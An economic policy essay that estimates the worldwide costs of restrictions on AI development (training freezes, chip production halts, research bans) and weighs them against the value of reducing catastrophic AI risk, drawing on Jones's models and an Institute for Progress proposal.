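President Trump and his advisers have treated AI's contribution to economic growth as a reason not to regulate the technology. Estimates of that contribution for 2025 range from zero to 92 percent of US growth, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Most of the disagreement is about imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when a company buys a $1 million server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million and GDP stays the same. Computing equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and Asian factories make much of it.

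*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, subtracts these imports and estimates that AI investment added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (reported in Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). AI investment added only 0.14 points in the previous quarter, because imports cancelled most of a 0.75-point contribution. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) attributes about a third of this year's growth to AI.

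These estimates measure the effect of rising spending. If AI investment merely stopped rising, the economy would lose that contribution to growth but stay at its present size. A halt in chip production would do more, because it would also remove most of the existing spending. The United States has received 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, so suppose that it also accounts for $700 billion of the yearly $1 trillion, and that 60 percent of this buys imports. A complete stop would then reduce US output by

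$700 billion × 0.4 = $280 billion

or 0.9 percent of a $31 trillion economy, until people found other work. Foreign suppliers would lose the other $420 billion.

Many of these suppliers are in South Korea and Taiwan, where TSMC is based. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and most high-bandwidth memory, as Soto and colleagues note. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, so South Korea could lose as much revenue as Taiwan. Both countries could sell some of the freed capacity to makers of phones and computers, though at lower prices. Nvidia has fewer other sales to rely on. If its 5.9 million AI chips this year sell for $40,000 each, which is a guess, a halt would cost it about $240 billion a year in sales.

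### What frontier developers do with their compute

A limit on training redirects spending rather than stopping it, because the chips already exist. Anthropic's prospectus shows how much spending could move. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27 percent of this went to serving customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Across the industry, the proportions are roughly reversed, so a rule that reserved 70 percent of compute for outside customers would change Anthropic far more than an ordinary cloud company.

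Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the same period, or about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. It also said that customers wanted more than it could supply. Customers would therefore buy compute freed from training, although new customers would probably pay less than existing ones.

### The inputs to the estimate

The value of better models is the hardest figure to estimate. *No Summer Harvest*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, assumed that one new frontier model would raise productivity in American services by 3 percent, which would be worth about $500 billion a year. A reader objected that this ignored the cost of running the model. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how large the gains from AI will be. The estimate below uses $300 billion a year worldwide for each year's improvement in models, but the true figure could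 be several times lower or higher.

The value of AI equipment is a little easier to estimate. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate from published rental prices that a fully used AI data centre pays for itself in about a year. Large customers negotiate discounts, so the estimate assumes that each dollar invested produces 50 cents of services a year for five years. Deducting a fifth of the original cost each year leaves a net benefit of 30 cents a year.

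| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending | $1 trillion a year | Epoch AI |
| Share spent on computing equipment | 75% | Technology analysts |
| Frontier developers' compute for training and research | $100 billion a year | Assumed, about four times Anthropic's |
| Compute that a training freeze would free | $50 billion a year | Assumed |
| Compute that an algorithm ban would free | $50 billion a year | Assumed |
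| Revenue from each dollar of freed compute | $1 | Assumed |
| Benefit of one year's better models, once fully used | $300 billion a year | Assumed |
| Share of that benefit due to better algorithms | Half | Assumed |
| Time until a new model is fully used | 4 years, a quarter more each year | Assumed |
| Net benefit of each dollar of AI capital | 30 cents a year | Assumed |
| Resources left idle for a year | A fifth of production or research that stops | Assumed |
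| Spending on hardware research | $50 billion a year | Assumed |

### The cost of each restriction

Each restriction in the next table lasts one year. The costs are worldwide, in billions of dollars, and leave out any financial crisis.

| Restriction | Spending stopped or moved | Adjustment loss | Net benefits lost in year 1 | In year 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on frontier training | 50 | Near 0 | 25 | 150 | Up to 300 a year |
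| Halt in AI chip production | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 300 | 300 a year until the missing chips would have worn out |
| Freeze on hardware research | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 250 a year from about year 4 |
| Ban on algorithm research | 50 | Near 0 | 5 | 90 | Up to 170 a year |

A training freeze would cost a net $25 billion in its first year. Customers would have used the models it prevented at a quarter of their eventual level that year, and that use would have been worth $75 billion. Selling the freed compute to other customers would recover $50 billion. AI developers would lose money first, because they would have no new product to sell. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and developers could still train specialised scientific models below the ceiling.

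After the freeze, every new model arrives a year late, so the yearly loss rises towards $300 billion. If developers instead catch up quickly using the hardware that accumulated during the freeze, most of the later losses disappear, but so does much of the intended delay.

**A chip halt** costs the most in the first two years. Chipmakers would lose sales immediately, and companies with half-built data centres would have no new chips to put in them. Researchers and hospitals would compete with AI companies for existing chips.

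Buyers of ordinary computers might gain from a halt. Computer prices had fallen for decades, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026 because AI companies were buying so much of the same technology, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. The AI boom has also drawn construction workers away from other projects. A halt would reverse some of this, which is one reason to assume that only a fifth of the resources would stand idle.

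**Hardware research freeze.** Nothing changes for users until the chips already in development run out. After about three years, performance per dollar is a year behind, and $750 billion of equipment does less work than it otherwise would. The loss is

$750 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.49) ≈ $250 billion a year

Engineers and toolmakers would bear the costs first, followed by buyers of AI chips. The table does not include phones and medical scanners, which would also improve more slowly if the freeze covered transistors or packaging.

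**Algorithm research ban.** In the first year, users lose about $38 billion in better models and $17 billion because existing models don't become cheaper to run. The compute freed by the ban offsets $50 billion of this. The table leaves out what might be the largest cost, which falls on scientists in other fields who could no longer tell whether their work was legal.

The training estimate depends heavily on the value of better models. If a year's improvement is worth $100 billion a year, a training freeze saves $25 billion in its first year, but if it is worth $1 trillion, the freeze costs $200 billion.

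### Why a training freeze becomes more expensive

A training freeze would cost the economy little at first because people have not yet made full use of existing models. Soto and colleagues cite surveys showing that even companies that have adopted AI make only shallow use of it. Knightley cites data from two banks suggesting that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of that growth came from better models, so spending would probably rise more slowly during a freeze, but companies could still make much more use of the models they have.

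If the freeze continues, the losses accumulate. In the second year, users lose half the value of the first missing generation and a quarter of the second. Before subtracting what the freed compute earns, the yearly losses are:

- year 1: $75 billion
- year 2: $225 billion
- year 3: $450 billion

A three-year freeze would cost $750 billion while it lasts, ten times as much as a one-year freeze. Companies would also have a growing incentive to break the rules. *No Summer Harvest* argues that training a new model would bring a much larger economic gain if people already used existing models widely.

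### Investors and the danger of a financial shock

AI companies have signed computing contracts that they could not easily cancel. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and about 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The five largest data-centre companies have promised about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A chip halt could leave these companies paying rent on empty buildings.

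Share prices would also fall, but adding that whole loss to the table would double-count some of the costs. Shares fall when investors expect lower profits, and the benefits lost already include those profits. The fall could cause additional harm by making people feel poorer and spend less, and by leading borrowers to default.

Knightley calculates that American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and assumes that each extra dollar leads to about 1.5 cents of spending. If a restriction wiped out a third of that gain, spending would fall by

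$11 trillion × 0.015 = $165 billion

or about half a percent of GDP. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) reaches a similar figure another way. If household wealth merely stopped growing for a year, GDP growth would fall by about two thirds of a percentage point.

Debt could make the shock worse. In their latest quarter, the five largest spenders invested $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). The companies also depend on one another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing. If Anthropic got into trouble, they would lose both investment value and sales.

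A crash could happen without any new restriction. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in one day this autumn, even though it had just reported that its cloud revenue had doubled. In November, 52 percent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce cuts within six months. If the boom is about to end anyway, a restriction would cost less than the table shows, because some of the spending would have stopped without it.

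A training freeze is probably less financially dangerous than a chip halt, because data centres could keep earning money from existing models. A chip halt would hurt Nvidia and its suppliers most, but it would raise the value of chips that cloud companies already own.

### What a lower risk is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out how much a society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), he starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth

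0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or about 5 percent of GDP, although the right amount depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's full model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if future generations count for nothing. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

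The best level of spending depends strongly on the assumptions. Klement on Investing's *preventing the terminator scenario* gives a figure of 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is half as large as in Jones's main case, 5.9 percent if the spending removes 20 percent of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if future generations count.

The same method can test whether a restriction is worth its cost. The United States has about 340 million people, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans alone. Over two years, the training freeze in the table would cost $175 billion and the chip halt $650 billion. The next table assumes that each would remove a hundredth of the risk.

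| Risk of catastrophe without the restriction | Value of removing a hundredth of it | Training freeze worthwhile? | Chip halt worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $34 billion | No | No |
| 1% | $340 billion | Yes | No |
| 10% | $3.4 trillion | Yes | Yes |

People who put the risk at 10 percent and people who put it at 0.1 percent can therefore accept the same cost estimates and still disagree about the policy. The case for a restriction also depends heavily on the share of the risk it removes, which is zero if nobody uses the extra time and negative if a less careful rival takes the lead.

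Delay also costs lives. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a one-year freeze delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, the loss would be

30,000 × $10 million = $300 billion

That is more than the total two-year cost of the training freeze in the table. If the advances would have prevented 10 percent of deaths, the freeze would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points to offset the lives lost. Delayed medical advances are probably the strongest economic objection to a long freeze, ahead of losses to business.

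Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, so the argument for paying to reduce the risk does not depend on the welfare of people who will live thousands of years from now. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

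### How much growth to give up

In another paper, Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for unusually fast growth. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an essay for non-economists, summarises and extends that paper.

A simple version shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year but carries a yearly extinction risk δ, and that society can stop using it after T years. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth v times a year's consumption, and that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Society then chooses T to maximise

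e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

and the best time to stop is

T = 1 ÷ δ − v ÷ g

With growth of 10 percent, a yearly risk of 1 percent and v equal to 6, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not use the AI at all. Use is justified only when the yearly risk is below the growth rate divided by v, which is about 1.7 percent in this case. If AI adds only 1 percentage point to growth, that threshold falls to 0.17 percent.

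The assumption about welfare matters as much as the risk. If extra consumption loses value faster as people grow richer (risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the answer at a yearly risk of 1 percent falls from 40 years to about four and a half, and the accepted chance of extinction falls to 4 percent. Because richer people have more to lose and less to gain from further consumption, an already rich society should be more cautious. In the essay, the case for accepting high risks also weakens if the economy can grow without advanced AI. The essay also covers a pause for safety work, which the simple version leaves out.

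### Redirecting resources instead of slowing everything

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed policies that would be worthwhile even if the risks turned out to be small. It set five criteria. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves harmless
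- avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The institute favours redirecting resources over a general slowdown. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous, and at what level. If companies reached that level, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

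The cost estimates support part of this approach. A training freeze is cheap in its first year because companies can sell the compute it frees, while a chip halt leaves factories and buildings idle. But redirecting resources still has a cost if it delays better models, and that cost grows each year, as it does under a freeze. The institute also leaves the hardest decisions for later, including where to set the thresholds and whether the government should influence how companies use the freed resources. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, are not certain that the benefits of such a policy would outweigh its drawbacks.

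The preparations they recommend now are far cheaper than any of the restrictions. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests advanced models. By Jones's method, a year of that funding would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in 40 million.
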